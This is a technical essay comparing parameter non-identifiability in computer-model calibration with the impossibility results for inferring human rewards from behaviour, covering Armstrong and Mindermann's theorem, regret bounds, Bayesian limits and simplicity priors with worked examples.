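The proof compares a reward function with its opposite. It takes the reward function R with the largest gap between the best policy's total, M, and the worst policy's total, m. If the machine's policy earns v under R, its regret is M − v. If the true reward is −R instead, all totals change sign, so the best possible total is −m, the machine earns −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is at least half of that. The machine can't find out which case it is in, because R and −R are both compatible with everything it has observed.

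Everitt and colleagues assume that every reward function and every form of corruption is possible, and they add up rewards over a fixed number of steps. Their rewards run from 0 to 1, so they pair each R with 1 − R rather than −R. The argument needs only that the opposite of the chosen reward is also possible and fits the same observations. The proof would not apply to an observer who could exclude the reversed pairs, even if he knew little else about how people plan.

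The bound is also only half of the worst possible regret, which is very little in an environment where all policies earn nearly the same. It applies to the least favourable reward function, however improbable that function may be. A machine that sends the man in because he seems to enjoy himself may be exactly right, but it has no guarantee that it is. In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as "near-maximal", which is stronger than the half that the bound establishes, although fixed rules do reach the maximum in the betting example.

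### Whether the theorem is trivial

The proof is not very impressive, because it relies on a planner that ignores the reward it is given. If a person's desires have no effect on his actions, we can't infer his desires from his actions. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result is "not surprising given there are no assumptions about the planning algorithm". Everitt and colleagues say much the same of their own theorem, since allowing every form of corruption leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one.

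The NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann disagreed about how much this mattered. One praised the generality of the set-up. Another doubted that the paper would have much impact, because researchers already knew that rewards were ambiguous and their methods performed well enough. A third objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the no-free-lunch theorem, with a corruption function in place of the planner. This reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the authors' response, but still saw "not much novelty" in the theorem and advised them to emphasise their argument that a preference for simple explanations does not help. The published paper presents that argument as its main result and credits Everitt and colleagues with the regret bound.

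The third reviewer seems to be right about the novelty of the bound. It is harder to settle whether the ambiguity matters in practice. Some evidence suggests that existing methods are good enough. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such methods can do well on many well-specified problems. But most travellers probably choose routes fairly well, so assuming that they are roughly rational does little harm.

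Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She may have wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later than she did and overestimated it. Both explanations involve a systematic error that people could make, and an observer who treats her lateness as random noise can't choose between them.

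Even if we accept only planners that respond to what the person wants, behaviour still does not determine the reward, which somewhat weakens the complaint that planners are unrestricted. The misjudging planner in the table meets this requirement. It adds 0.6 to the man's score of −0.5 for going in with cash, so the total is positive and he goes in. If he came to dislike losing money more, and the score fell to −0.7, the total would be negative and he would walk on. An observer can construct such a planner for any reward function by adding just enough to the score of each observed action to put it slightly ahead of the alternatives. This construction does not appear in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, but it shows that the theorem doesn't depend on planners that ignore what the person wants. To reject the planner in the table, the observer would have to know that people do not misjudge bets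 by that much.

Daniel Filan raised a related objection with Armstrong after an online talk about the result. He said that anything that helps to produce decisions counts as a preference in the model, whereas the ordinary notion is richer because it implies that someone who prefers a thing is more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion was needed. He had tried assuming that knowledge and preferences are separate parts of the agent that combine to produce actions. He said this added structure removed "huge amounts of possibilities" but left far too many.

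The 2017 blog post gives an example where all the remaining possibilities are reasonable. An agent presses one button repeatedly, and the agent changes to the other button whenever an outsider presses a switch. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from some constraint. Or it may always want to press whichever button it is pressing, in which case the switch changes its tastes. None of these explanations requires the agent to ignore its own desires, and a complete record of the button presses fits all three.

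So the objection to the proof of Theorem 1 is fair, but the ambiguity remains under several restrictions that would make the proof fail. The observer needs information about which errors people make, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that he must add it to the data as a normative assumption. Later researchers have mostly accepted this limit and worked within it. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) cite the theorem in *Supervised Reward Inference* as the reason any method must either assume how rewards lead to behaviour or learn it from people whose rewards are already known.

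## The proposition both results share, and where their structures differ

The engineer can pick any efficiency and find a discrepancy that accounts for the rest of the machine's output. The observer can pick any reward function and find a planner that turns it into the man's policy. One proposition covers both cases, but it leaves out some differences between a discrepancy and a planner.

### The proposition and its premises

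Suppose that two unknowns, a and b, produce an observable c by a known rule g, so that c = g(a, b). The proposition is:

*If for every a some b gives g(a, b) = c, then c rules out no a.*

The proposition follows because observing c can rule out a value of a only if no b combines with that value to give c, and the condition guarantees that some b does. So a is not identifiable if it has at least two possible values. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two hidden causes observationally equivalent when they give the data the same distribution. Under the proposition's condition, the equivalent pairs (a, b) include every possible value of a.

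No published work appears to derive both results from one statement, so the proposition and the matching in this table are reconstructed from the two sets of definitions.

| | Calibration | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| a, the quantity wanted | Parameter θ | Reward function R |
| b, the source of error | Discrepancy δ | Planner p |
| c, what unlimited data reveal | Real output r | Policy π |
| g, the rule | f(x, θ) + δ(x) | p(R) |
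| A b that completes any a | r(x) − f(x, θ) | The planner that always returns π |

The derivation needs data that reveal c completely but carry no other information about a or b. In *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, Tuo and Wu (2015) give the engineer such data. They assume readings without noise and note that she could not determine the pair (θ, δ) even if she knew both the real response and the simulator as complete functions. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise assume the observer knows the man's whole policy.

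Any a must also be able to occur with any b. An engineer who merely suspects that inefficient machines have more friction still satisfies this premise, because she allows every combination. She would violate it if she were certain that every machine with an efficiency below 0.5 must lose at least a tenth of its output to friction.

Finally, for every a there must be some b that combines with it to produce what was observed, and the entries in the table's last row guarantee this. A less extreme planner would also work, as long as it turns the chosen reward into the observed policy. Under these premises, any efficiency is consistent with the machine's output, and any reward is consistent with the man's policy.

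The last premise matters most, as we can see by removing it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study an observer who fixes the planner in advance. They call this planner a behavioural model, and they group together reward functions that it turns into the same policy. Learning the policy then rules out every reward function outside a single group, though that group may still contain many. An observer who doesn't know the planner can't rule out any reward functions.

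### Belief after unlimited data

The observer might still come to think some rewards more probable than others, even though he can't rule any out. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) showed that a Bayesian analysis of a non-identified model is always possible if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one. But for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

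*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2016) describes an example of Poirier's that amounts to a constant discrepancy. Each reading is the sum of an unknown θ and an error whose average, λ, is also unknown. The readings can determine θ + λ but not θ or λ separately, just as x + y = 10 does not determine x or y.

The general rule follows from the fact that the data depend on a and b only through c. For discrete unknowns,

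P(a | data) = Σ P(a | c) P(c | data),

where the sum runs over the possible values of c. More data change only the second factor. As they accumulate, P(c | data) concentrates on the true c, and the belief about a settles at P(a | c). If the priors on a and b are independent, this limit is

P(a | c) ∝ P(a) × total prior probability of the b's with g(a, b) = c.

The analyst takes her prior over pairs, deletes the incompatible ones, and rescales the rest. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) makes the same point about models whose unknowns divide into a part that governs the data and a part that does not. For any data, the distribution of the second part given the first is the same in the posterior as in the prior. Jiang credits Moon and Schorfheide (2012) with a rigorous proof of the limit.

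Both cases already contained versions of this formula. The engineer's version used the prior density of the discrepancy curve that each efficiency required. The observer's version summed over planners. Each planner either produces the policy from a given reward or doesn't, so the sum is the total prior probability of the planners that do.

The formula also implies that belief about a stays at its prior if the b's that complete each a have the same total probability. This happened when the observer thought all 4⁸¹ planners equally likely. If some values of a have more probable completions than others, belief shifts towards them. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* (2010) points out that even a flat prior over several unknowns can give a posterior for one of them that is not flat, because of the shape of the region the data leave open.

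Gustafson's main example is an HIV survey of 787 people, with 699 negative results, 52 positive results and 36 missing ones. The survey cannot show what share of the missing results would have been positive. If that share has a flat prior from 0 to 1, its posterior is the same flat distribution for any data. In an unlimited survey with the same proportions, the prevalence of HIV could be anything from 6.6% to 11.2%, with every value equally probable. The proposition's condition fails here, so the data can rule out some values, such as a prevalence of 20%, which no share of the missing results could produce.

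An analyst might suspect that the missing results resemble the observed ones, which would put the prevalence at 6.9%. The survey cannot test this assumption, because it did not record whether the people with missing results had HIV, but it can change the assumption's probability. Gustafson starts that probability at one half, and the 787 results raise it to 0.789 because of his priors on how many results would be missing. Under the assumption he treats every share of missing results as equally likely, while without it he gives most weight to shares near one half, so the small number of missing results favours the assumption. By his formula, an unlimited survey with the same proportions would raise the probability only to 0.792.

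A prior can also let the analyst learn an unidentified quantity exactly. Florens and Simoni give the example of readings centred on θ₁ + θ₂, with a prior that allows only pairs in which θ₁ = θ₂. If the sum is 10, θ₁ and θ₂ must each be 5. They call this kind of identification completely artificial in models with finitely many unknown numbers, although some priors over functions can achieve it less crudely. The proposition still holds for what the data alone can rule out.

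### One choice between A and B

A small invented example illustrates the limit. A man chooses between A and B, and an observer thinks he is equally likely to want either. The observer considers four planners the man might have, and thinks that the man's planner is independent of what he wants.

| Planner | Prior probability | Choice if he wants A | Choice if he wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises | 0.60 | A | B |
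| Minimises | 0.10 | B | A |
| Always takes A | 0.15 | A | A |
| Always takes B | 0.15 | B | B |

The man takes A. If he wants A, he must be a maximiser or someone who always takes A, and these planners have a total probability of 0.75. If he wants B, he must be a minimiser or someone who always takes A, and these planners have a total probability of 0.25. He was equally likely to want A or B before he chose, so the probability that he wants A is now 0.75.

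The next day the man faces the same choice and takes A again. The observer learns nothing, because every pair consistent with his first choice also predicted the second. The probability is still 0.75 after a thousand days of the same choice.

Suppose instead that the observer knew the man tries to take what he wants but slips at random one time in four, independently each day. Seeing him take A once would again give a probability of 0.75 that he wants A. Seeing it twice would give 0.9, and ten times would give more than 0.9999. The first day's evidence is equally strong in both cases, but later days add to it only when the mistakes are random.

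If each of the four planners has a prior of 0.25, the planners that would make the man choose A have a total prior of 0.5 whichever option he wants, so seeing him choose A leaves the probability that he wants A at 0.5. It stays at 0.5 whenever the maximiser and the minimiser are equally probable, however likely he is to choose by habit. The 0.75 therefore comes from the observer's opinion that people usually take what they want. A second observer who swapped the priors for maximising and minimising would give a probability of 0.25 after the same thousand days, and watching him for longer would not bring the two observers closer to agreement.

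### How much the wanted quantity leaves open

Once the engineer chooses an efficiency, such as 0.45, her readings determine a single discrepancy curve over the range she has measured. But choosing a reward function does not determine the planner, because a planner assigns a policy to every reward function and the man's behaviour shows only the policy assigned to the one he actually has. In the earlier example with two states and 81 reward functions, each reward function is compatible with 4⁸⁰ planners, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

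If the engineer learns from a reliable source that the efficiency is 0.65, she knows the friction loss at every effort she has measured. If the man who took A truthfully tells the observer that he wants A, however, the observer still has to consider both a maximiser, with a probability of 0.8, and a man who always takes A, with a probability of 0.2. The observer doesn't know whether the man would switch to B if his tastes changed.

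The same difference appears if we swap the roles of a and b. The engineer's readings rule out nearly every discrepancy curve, while the man's policy rules out almost no planners. The only curves left are r(x) − θx for some number θ. A discrepancy of zero isn't one of them, because no efficiency makes the ideal formula match the machine.

Part of this difference comes from how much each unknown has to describe. Kennedy and O'Hagan's δ(x) describes the error only at the true parameter value. Suppose a second machine had an efficiency of 0.9 and lost work by the same formula, so that it delivered 0.9x/(1 + x/20). At an effort of 4 its loss would be 0.60 instead of 0.43, so the first machine's discrepancy curve would be wrong for it. To describe both machines, the engineer would need an error function δ(x, θ) with a separate curve for each efficiency. Readings from the first machine would constrain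 this function only at an efficiency of 0.65, just as the man's behaviour constrains his planner only at his actual reward.

### Whether data can refute the simple model

If the engineer leaves out δ, her readings can show that the simulator is wrong. The machine delivers 0.62 units of work at an effort of 1 and 3.0 at an effort of 6, which would require efficiencies of 0.62 and 0.50, so no single line through the origin passes through both points. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives a general version of this check. It defines a model as misspecified when no parameter value is compatible with the distribution of the data, and treats a high posterior probability of misspecification as strong evidence against the model's assumptions.

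Assuming that the man is fully rational is the observer's counterpart to leaving out δ. If the reward can be any function, every policy is consistent with this assumption, because the reward function R_π, which rewards him for whatever he does, makes his policy optimal even for someone who plans far ahead. The observer will therefore never discover that the assumption is wrong, although an engineer who leaves out δ may discover her mistake.

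According to Skalse and Abate, an assumed behavioural model may be unable to explain the data when the person's real way of acting produces policies that the model never produces. In their example, an algorithm is built on the assumption that people always act the same way in the same state, but its data come from someone who acts at random. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this case by assuming that the man never randomises.

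The example with A and B shows that behaviour may reveal nothing about rationality. The observer's probability that the man maximises is 0.6 before he chooses, and it remains 0.6 whether he takes A or B. Gustafson finds the same thing in some of his models, where no data can change the relative probability of an assumption and its alternative. In other models, a false assumption is eventually refuted as data accumulate, but only for some true values of the unknowns.

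Once the engineer adds δ, she can no longer refute her model, because for any output there is a discrepancy that fits it. In *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, Cademartori (2023) finds that expanding a Bayesian model tends to make its parameters harder to identify, the model harder to refute, or both. In one of his examples, a model of two readings has a coefficient that affects only the second. The model predicts that the first reading will be zero apart from noise, so a large first reading would count against it.

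Suppose we add another predictor with its own coefficient. If it closely resembles the original predictor, the two coefficients become hard to tell apart, but a large first reading is still evidence against the model. If it affects only the first reading, the original coefficient is as easy to estimate as before, but the model can fit any first reading. A discrepancy that can take any value at each effort has both disadvantages, because it is confounded with the efficiency and lets the model fit any data.

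### The size of the required error

The engineer can compare efficiencies by how much discrepancy each one needs. Tuo and Wu measure discrepancy by the L₂ distance, the square root of the integral of the squared error over the range of inputs. Dividing this by the square root of the range's length gives a typical error. For efforts from 0 to 4, the typical error is 0.05 at an efficiency of 0.566, 0.20 at the true value of 0.65, 1.0 at an efficiency of 1, and 1.3 at an efficiency of 0. An efficiency of −0.65 would need a discrepancy of 4.8 at an effort of 4, more than twice the machine's output there. All of these efficiencies are possible, but the engineer has grounds for thinking some far-fetched.

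The observer cannot reject the reversed pair (−p, −R) for being much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and two minus signs add very little to a program. The reversed pair is therefore about as simple as the original, even though it implies that the man wants the opposite.

The observer could instead measure a planner's error by the number of states in which it fails to choose the best action. By this measure, the reversed pair is far worse than the greedy one. But when rewards are unrestricted, the greedy pair is always available, and it contains no mistakes. Preferring small errors would therefore lead the observer to conclude that nobody ever makes a mistake, while it would lead the engineer to an estimate of 0.566, which is wrong but fairly close.

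### Adding an error and acting on a reward

The engineer adds the discrepancy δ to the simulator's output, so she can find it by subtraction. We can't subtract a reward function from a policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann need the indifferent planner for their proof.

We can remove much of this difference by rewriting the problem. Write 1 for going into the betting shop and 0 for walking on, and let f(s, R) be what a fully rational man with reward R would do in state s. The man's behaviour is then

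π(s) = f(s, R) + δ(s),

which is Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation with a rational planner as the simulator. If the man wants only money, f is 0 in both states. He goes in when he has cash, so δ is 1 in that state and 0 in the other. If he enjoys betting enough to justify the cost, f already matches his behaviour and δ is 0 in both states. As with the machine, each reward now requires exactly one discrepancy.

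The rewritten equation describes what the man does wrong but not why. Suppose one man with no love of betting goes in because he slightly overestimates his chances, and another goes in from habit. Both have the same δ. If losing money came to matter more to them, the first might stay out while the second went on betting. A planner can represent this difference but δ(s) cannot, so the additive form loses the information that made the planner harder to identify than a discrepancy.

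### When the reward has few parameters

So far the reward could be any function, whereas the machine's simulator had only one parameter, so limiting the reward to a few parameters makes the comparison fairer. In another invented example, the betting shop posts the average loss per visit, L, which is £1, £2 or £3 depending on the evening. The man cares about money and gets e pounds' worth of pleasure from each visit. His reward is e − L for going in and 0 for walking on, so e is the only unknown in the reward.

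This makes full rationality refutable. A rational man goes in when e is greater than L, so if he goes in at £3 he must also go in at £1 and £2. Only four of the eight possible policies fit this rule (ignoring evenings when e equals L). If he goes in at £1 and £3 but not at £2, no value of e explains his choices, just as no straight line fit the machine's behaviour.

The observer would then know that something is wrong, but not what. The man may be irrational, or the reward function may leave out a reason he has for avoiding the £2 evenings, such as a brother-in-law who works at the shop on those nights. If the reward function were unrestricted, the observer could always have added such a reason and gone on believing that the man is rational.

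However, limiting the reward alone does not make e identifiable. If the planner is unrestricted, a planner that always returns the observed policy completes every value of e, so the proposition still applies. To learn anything definite about e, the observer must also restrict the planner.

Suppose he assumes that the man's only error is to underestimate the loss by a constant b. The man then goes in when e + b is greater than L. If the man goes in at £1 and £2 but not at £3, e + b lies between 2 and 3. He may get £2.50 worth of pleasure from a visit and judge the loss correctly, or he may get no pleasure and underestimate the loss by £2.50. The planner's error b now adds to e, the unknown in the reward, as in Poirier's example where only θ + λ was identifiable. Removing the contrast between adding an error and acting on a reward required restricting the planner as well as the reward.

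The error can also be measured in pounds. For each extra pound of pleasure the observer attributes to the man, the observer must attribute a pound less of misjudgement. He can therefore ask which errors are plausible, as the engineer does with friction. If he knew roughly how far people misjudge such losses, he could rule out some values of e, and with them some explanations of why the man bets.

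The reversed pair has disappeared too, because its reward would be L − e, the reward of a man who likes losing money, and no value of e gives that reward. But this depends on which family of rewards the observer chose, not on how few parameters it has. Suppose he writes the reward as e − wL and lets both e and the weight on money, w, be positive or negative. Changing the sign of both then reverses the reward, and the planner that minimises the reversed reward fits the man's behaviour again. This family has only two parameters, but to rule out the reversed pair the observer must assume that w is positive, meaning that the man prefers having money to losing it.

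Limiting the possible rewards does not determine the planner, even when the observer knows the true reward. Suppose e can only be 0 or 2.5. A planner assigns a policy to each value, so with eight policies there are 64 planners. If the observer knows the man's behaviour and he truthfully says that e is 0, eight planners remain, one for each policy he might follow if e were 2.5. The observer could predict how the man would act if he came to enjoy betting only by restricting the planner, for example by assuming a constant misjudgement b.

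## What smoothness and simplicity priors select

Data alone can't rule out any efficiency or reward function, so the engineer's and the observer's conclusions depend on their priors. Ideally, those priors would come from knowing how friction works or how people misjudge bets. Without that knowledge, the engineer can prefer smooth errors to jagged ones, as her Gaussian process prior already does, and the observer can prefer simple explanations to complicated ones. Preferring smooth errors usually picks out one efficiency, though often the wrong one. The observer who prefers simple explanations still can't determine whether the man loves betting or hates it.

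### The efficiency that needs the smoothest error

Tuo and Wu worked out what value the parameter estimate in the Kennedy–O'Hagan model converges to as readings fill the range of inputs. They simplified the model by assuming that the simulator takes no time to run, the readings have no noise, and the discrepancy has a zero-mean Gaussian process prior with covariance σ²Φ, where Φ is a known correlation function and σ² is the square of the scale. They also replaced the Bayesian analysis with maximum likelihood, which picks the θ and σ² that make the data most probable.

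Let ε be the list of errors r(x) − f(x, θ) at the n readings, and let Φ also stand for the matrix of correlations between those readings. Leaving out a term that depends on neither θ nor σ², the log-likelihood is

−(n/2) log σ² − C(θ)/(2σ²), where C(θ) = εᵀΦ⁻¹ε.

The parameter θ enters only through C(θ), so the most likely θ is the one with the smallest C. If the errors at different readings were unrelated, C would be the sum of their squares, and minimising it would be ordinary least squares. With correlated errors, C also depends on how the error changes between readings. If the errors at two readings have a correlation of 0.9, errors of 1 and 1 give a C of about 1.05, while errors of 1 and −1 give a C of 20. The errors are the same size in both cases, but under the prior neighbouring errors tend to be alike, so a change of sign is very unlikely.

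As the readings fill the range, C(θ) approaches the squared native norm of the whole error curve. The curve can be written as a sum of standard waves, from slow to fast, with amplitudes aᵢ. The Gaussian process prior gives each amplitude a variance λᵢ (for σ² = 1), which falls towards zero for faster waves. The ordinary squared size of the curve is the sum of the aᵢ², and its squared native norm is the sum of the aᵢ²/λᵢ. If the variance is 1 for a slow wave's amplitude and 0.0001 for a fast one's, a slow wave of amplitude 3 adds 9 to the squared native norm, while a fast wave of amplitude 0.1 adds 100. Tuo and Wu show that a curve can be as small as we like and still have a large native norm.

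By their Theorem 4.2, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the value θ′ whose required discrepancy has the smallest native norm as the largest gap between readings shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that Φ has continuous second derivatives, that all the error curves are somewhat smoother than a finite native norm requires, and that only one value of θ achieves the smallest norm. The proof interpolates the n errors with a smooth curve built from Φ. The squared native norm of this curve is exactly C(θ), and its difference from the squared norm of the full error curve shrinks at least as fast as the square of the largest gap. Because the same bound holds for every θ, the value that minimizes C must converge to θ′.

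The calculation for the machine in an earlier section, which used an exponential correlation function and a correlation length of 2, shows the same effect. That function is too rough for Tuo and Wu's theorem, but its native norm has a simple formula. For a discrepancy δ over efforts from 0.1 to 4, the squared norm is

½[δ(0.1)² + δ(4)²] + ∫ [δ′(x)² + ¼δ(x)²] dx,

where δ′ is the slope of δ. The norm is smallest at an efficiency of 0.549, the estimate that the engineer reached with unlimited readings. Its square there is 0.016, compared with 0.021 at an efficiency of 0.565 and 0.19 at the true efficiency of 0.65. The real friction curve doesn't oscillate at all. The prior disfavours it because it starts near zero and keeps falling, and a lower efficiency would remove most of that slope. The estimate would be right only if the real friction curve contained nothing that a straight line through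 the origin could absorb, as measured by this norm. It does contain such a part, so the estimate is 0.10 too low.

### A small error rejected for its ripples

For the machine, minimising the native norm of the error and minimising its ordinary size give similar efficiencies. Tuo and Wu constructed an example in which the two methods give different answers. The calibration parameter has three possible values, and the analyst chooses among them using readings at 11 evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1. The correlation between errors at two inputs a distance d apart is exp(−d²). The table gives the error that each value leaves, its typical size, and C.

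| Error | Shape | Typical size | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single broad arch | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 2 | One passage through zero | 3.2 | 57.9 |
| 3 | The wave sin 2πx | 0.7 | 17,979 |

Tuo and Wu note that the third version of the simulator has the smallest error at every input. But maximum likelihood selects the first version, whose error is typically more than four times as large, because the third version's error oscillates. Tuo and Wu call this choice wrong. Kennedy and O'Hagan had described calibration as adjusting the parameter until the simulator's output fits the data, but here the method selects a version that fits worse.

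Estimating the correlation length from the data as well didn't avoid this when Tuo and Wu tried it. They used correlations of exp(−φd²), where a larger φ means a shorter correlation length, and let φ range from 1 to 6. The likelihood was highest for the first error with φ = 1, the longest correlation length allowed. It seemed to keep rising for still longer lengths, until the matrix became too nearly singular to compute with. With φ fixed above about 4, however, the likelihood would have ranked the three errors by size.

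This suggests a repair. Tuo and Wu prove in Theorem 5.2 that the estimate converges to the best-fit value if the analyst shortens the correlation length towards zero as readings accumulate, but more slowly than the gaps between readings shrink. With an exponential correlation function, the limiting estimate for the machine is 0.540 at a correlation length of 20, 0.549 at 2 and 0.563 at 0.2. But the theorem gives no rule for choosing the length when the number of readings is fixed, so Tuo and Wu prefer to estimate the best-fit value directly. Neither approach would lead the engineer to the true value of 0.65, because both target the best-fit value, which is different.

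The original method's preference for smoothness can also reasonably be defended because it helps with prediction, though not with finding the efficiency. Tuo and Wu concede that the method can predict the real system well even when its estimate of θ is poor. The final prediction adds the estimated discrepancy to the simulator's output, and a smooth discrepancy is easier to estimate from a few readings than a rippling one. In their example, 11 readings would determine the broad arch quite accurately, so the analyst could correct for it.

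### Choosing the scale or estimating it

The theorem concerns a single best estimate. How sure the engineer can be of that estimate depends on whether she chooses the scale of the discrepancy in advance or estimates it from the readings. Tuo and Wu don't discuss this difference, but it follows from their likelihood.

If she fixes σ², the log-likelihoods of two efficiencies θ₁ and θ₂ differ by [C(θ₂) − C(θ₁)]/(2σ²). Both values of C approach finite limits as readings accumulate, so their difference does too, and more readings eventually hardly change the relative probability of the two efficiencies. With a scale of 0.5, the true efficiency of 0.65 stays about 70% as plausible as 0.549, however many readings she takes.

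If she estimates σ² instead, its most likely value for a given θ is C(θ)/n. Substituting this into the log-likelihood gives −(n/2) log C(θ) plus a constant. The log-likelihoods of the two efficiencies now differ by (n/2) log[C(θ₂)/C(θ₁)], which grows in proportion to the number of readings. With enough readings, the likelihood of the efficiency with the larger C becomes negligible compared with that of the other, however small the difference in C.

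The next table gives the posterior standard deviation of the machine's efficiency, which is estimated at about 0.55 in every case. The range of efforts, the correlation function and the flat prior on the efficiency are the same as before, but the readings are now assumed to be noiseless. In the right-hand column, the engineer also has a prior on the scale that is flat in the logarithm of the scale.

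| Number of readings | Scale fixed at 0.5 | Scale estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.120 | 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.120 | 0.003 |
| Unlimited | 0.120 | 0 |

When the engineer estimates the scale of the discrepancy, the true efficiency is more than nine standard deviations from her estimate after 11 readings and about thirty after 91. She included the discrepancy to avoid being confidently wrong, but she still is, because the real error curve is much smoother than a typical draw from her prior. Extra readings add little new variation, so the estimated scale keeps falling, from about 0.04 with 11 readings to about 0.013 with 91. At that scale, even a modest increase in the required discrepancy is very improbable under her prior.

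Tuo and Wu left the prior on θ out of their analysis because they expected its influence to vanish as data accumulate. It does vanish when the analyst estimates σ², but if she fixes σ², the prior still matters however many readings she takes. Tuo and Wu also warn that their theorem may not hold when the readings are noisy, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate may not converge. The table therefore describes an idealised experiment, but it shows that a broad posterior can depend on a technical choice such as whether to fix σ².

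### Measuring simplicity by program length

A planner and a reward function have no obvious curve whose smoothness the observer could measure, but he can compare explanations of the man's behaviour by how simple they are. Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, and Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to showing that it doesn't solve the observer's problem.

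They again measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object, called its Kolmogorov complexity. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce them. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so an explanation that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's probability.

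The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For any two languages, an object's complexity in one differs from its complexity in the other by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But this constant can be arbitrarily large. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the man's true planner and reward, while every other pair takes a million symbols. Occam's razor would then select the right answer, but only because the designer had built that answer into the language.

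Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by listing operations that a reasonable language should express briefly. These include applying a planner to a reward function to get a policy, turning a policy into the indifferent planner or into the reward function R_π, and reversing the signs of both members of a pair. They call a language c-reasonable if converting any compatible pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or into its own reversal, adds at most c bits to its complexity. As evidence that c is small in ordinary languages, they point out that the greedy planner needs little more than a loop that compares the available actions' scores. They don't calculate c for any language, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable one.

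### What follows for the degenerate pairs

By Proposition 7, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy when the language is c-reasonable. The proof starts with that simplest pair. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, and a few more operations turn the policy into the indifferent, greedy or reversed greedy pair. By the definition of a c-reasonable language, the whole conversion adds at most c bits.

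Proposition 8 states that any compatible pair (p, R) and its reversal (−p, −R) also differ in complexity by at most c bits, because reversing the signs adds at most c bits and reversing them again restores the original pair.

Both proofs are complete if the language is c-reasonable. They show that the unwanted pairs are simple, but not whether the pair people would endorse is equally simple or simpler.

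An observer could respond by penalising slow programs as well as long ones. The greedy pair's program is short but slow. To decide what the man does in one state, the greedy planner computes the reward of every available action, and each computation runs the whole policy again to check whether the action matches it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalise slowness, one that adds the running time to the length of the program and one that adds its logarithm. The indifferent pair does well on both because it runs the policy only once. The greedy pair and its reversal do well only if the planner may read the source code of the reward function, since it can then detect that the code is a wrapper around the policy and run the policy directly. Armstrong and Mindermann state this result as Proposition 10 but only sketch the proof.

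Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't help either, because it leaves the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere. Limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the greedy pair, whose planner is almost as simple as possible. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs but not every mixture of them. For example, the planner could return the observed action regardless of the reward in some states, and greedily follow a reward for doing what the man does in the others. By moving states from one group to the other, an observer can divide the complexity between planner and reward in almost any proportion.

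### The explanation people would endorse

Most people watching the betting man would accept some explanation that combines ordinary desires with ordinary mistakes. In Conjecture 9, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that any such reasonable pair of desires and mistakes is more complex than the simplest pairs. They don't prove this, and they say they can't state it precisely. A formal definition of a reasonable pair would nearly solve the original problem, because an algorithm could then search for one.

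They offer three arguments for the conjecture. One is that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information about the person's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect people's judgements, an effect called anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. To explain one person's purchases, a reasonable pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for that person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need these details, because under them the person's loss is the same at every step.

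Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that people's judgements about rationality depend on more than the behaviour they are judging. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and experiments on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles where people disagree about what a rational person would do. Some participants in these experiments changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A pair that matches human judgement would therefore have to include information about who was judging, their culture, and perhaps how the question was put to them.

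The remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one. Economists' theory of revealed preference is the most explicit attempt, but it assumes that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann call this history "indicative – though not a proof".

An online critic of the paper objected that these arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. Human behaviour is complex too, since a very large and messy brain produces it. The shortest program might work by computing what the person wants and then applying the person's biases. If so, even the greedy and indifferent pairs would contain it, with a little extra code, and a search for the simplest explanation would find the reasonable pair first.

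For illustration, suppose the shortest program for the man's whole policy takes 1,000 bits, and the indifferent pair takes 1,020. If a reasonable explanation needs 50 bits beyond the policy to specify which of his habits are mistakes, it takes 1,050 bits, and the simplicity prior favours the indifferent pair by about a billion to one. If the reasonable explanation is itself the shortest program, it takes 1,000 bits, and the prior favours it by about a million to one. Proposition 7 allows both cases, because the indifferent pair is within 20 bits of the simplest in both.

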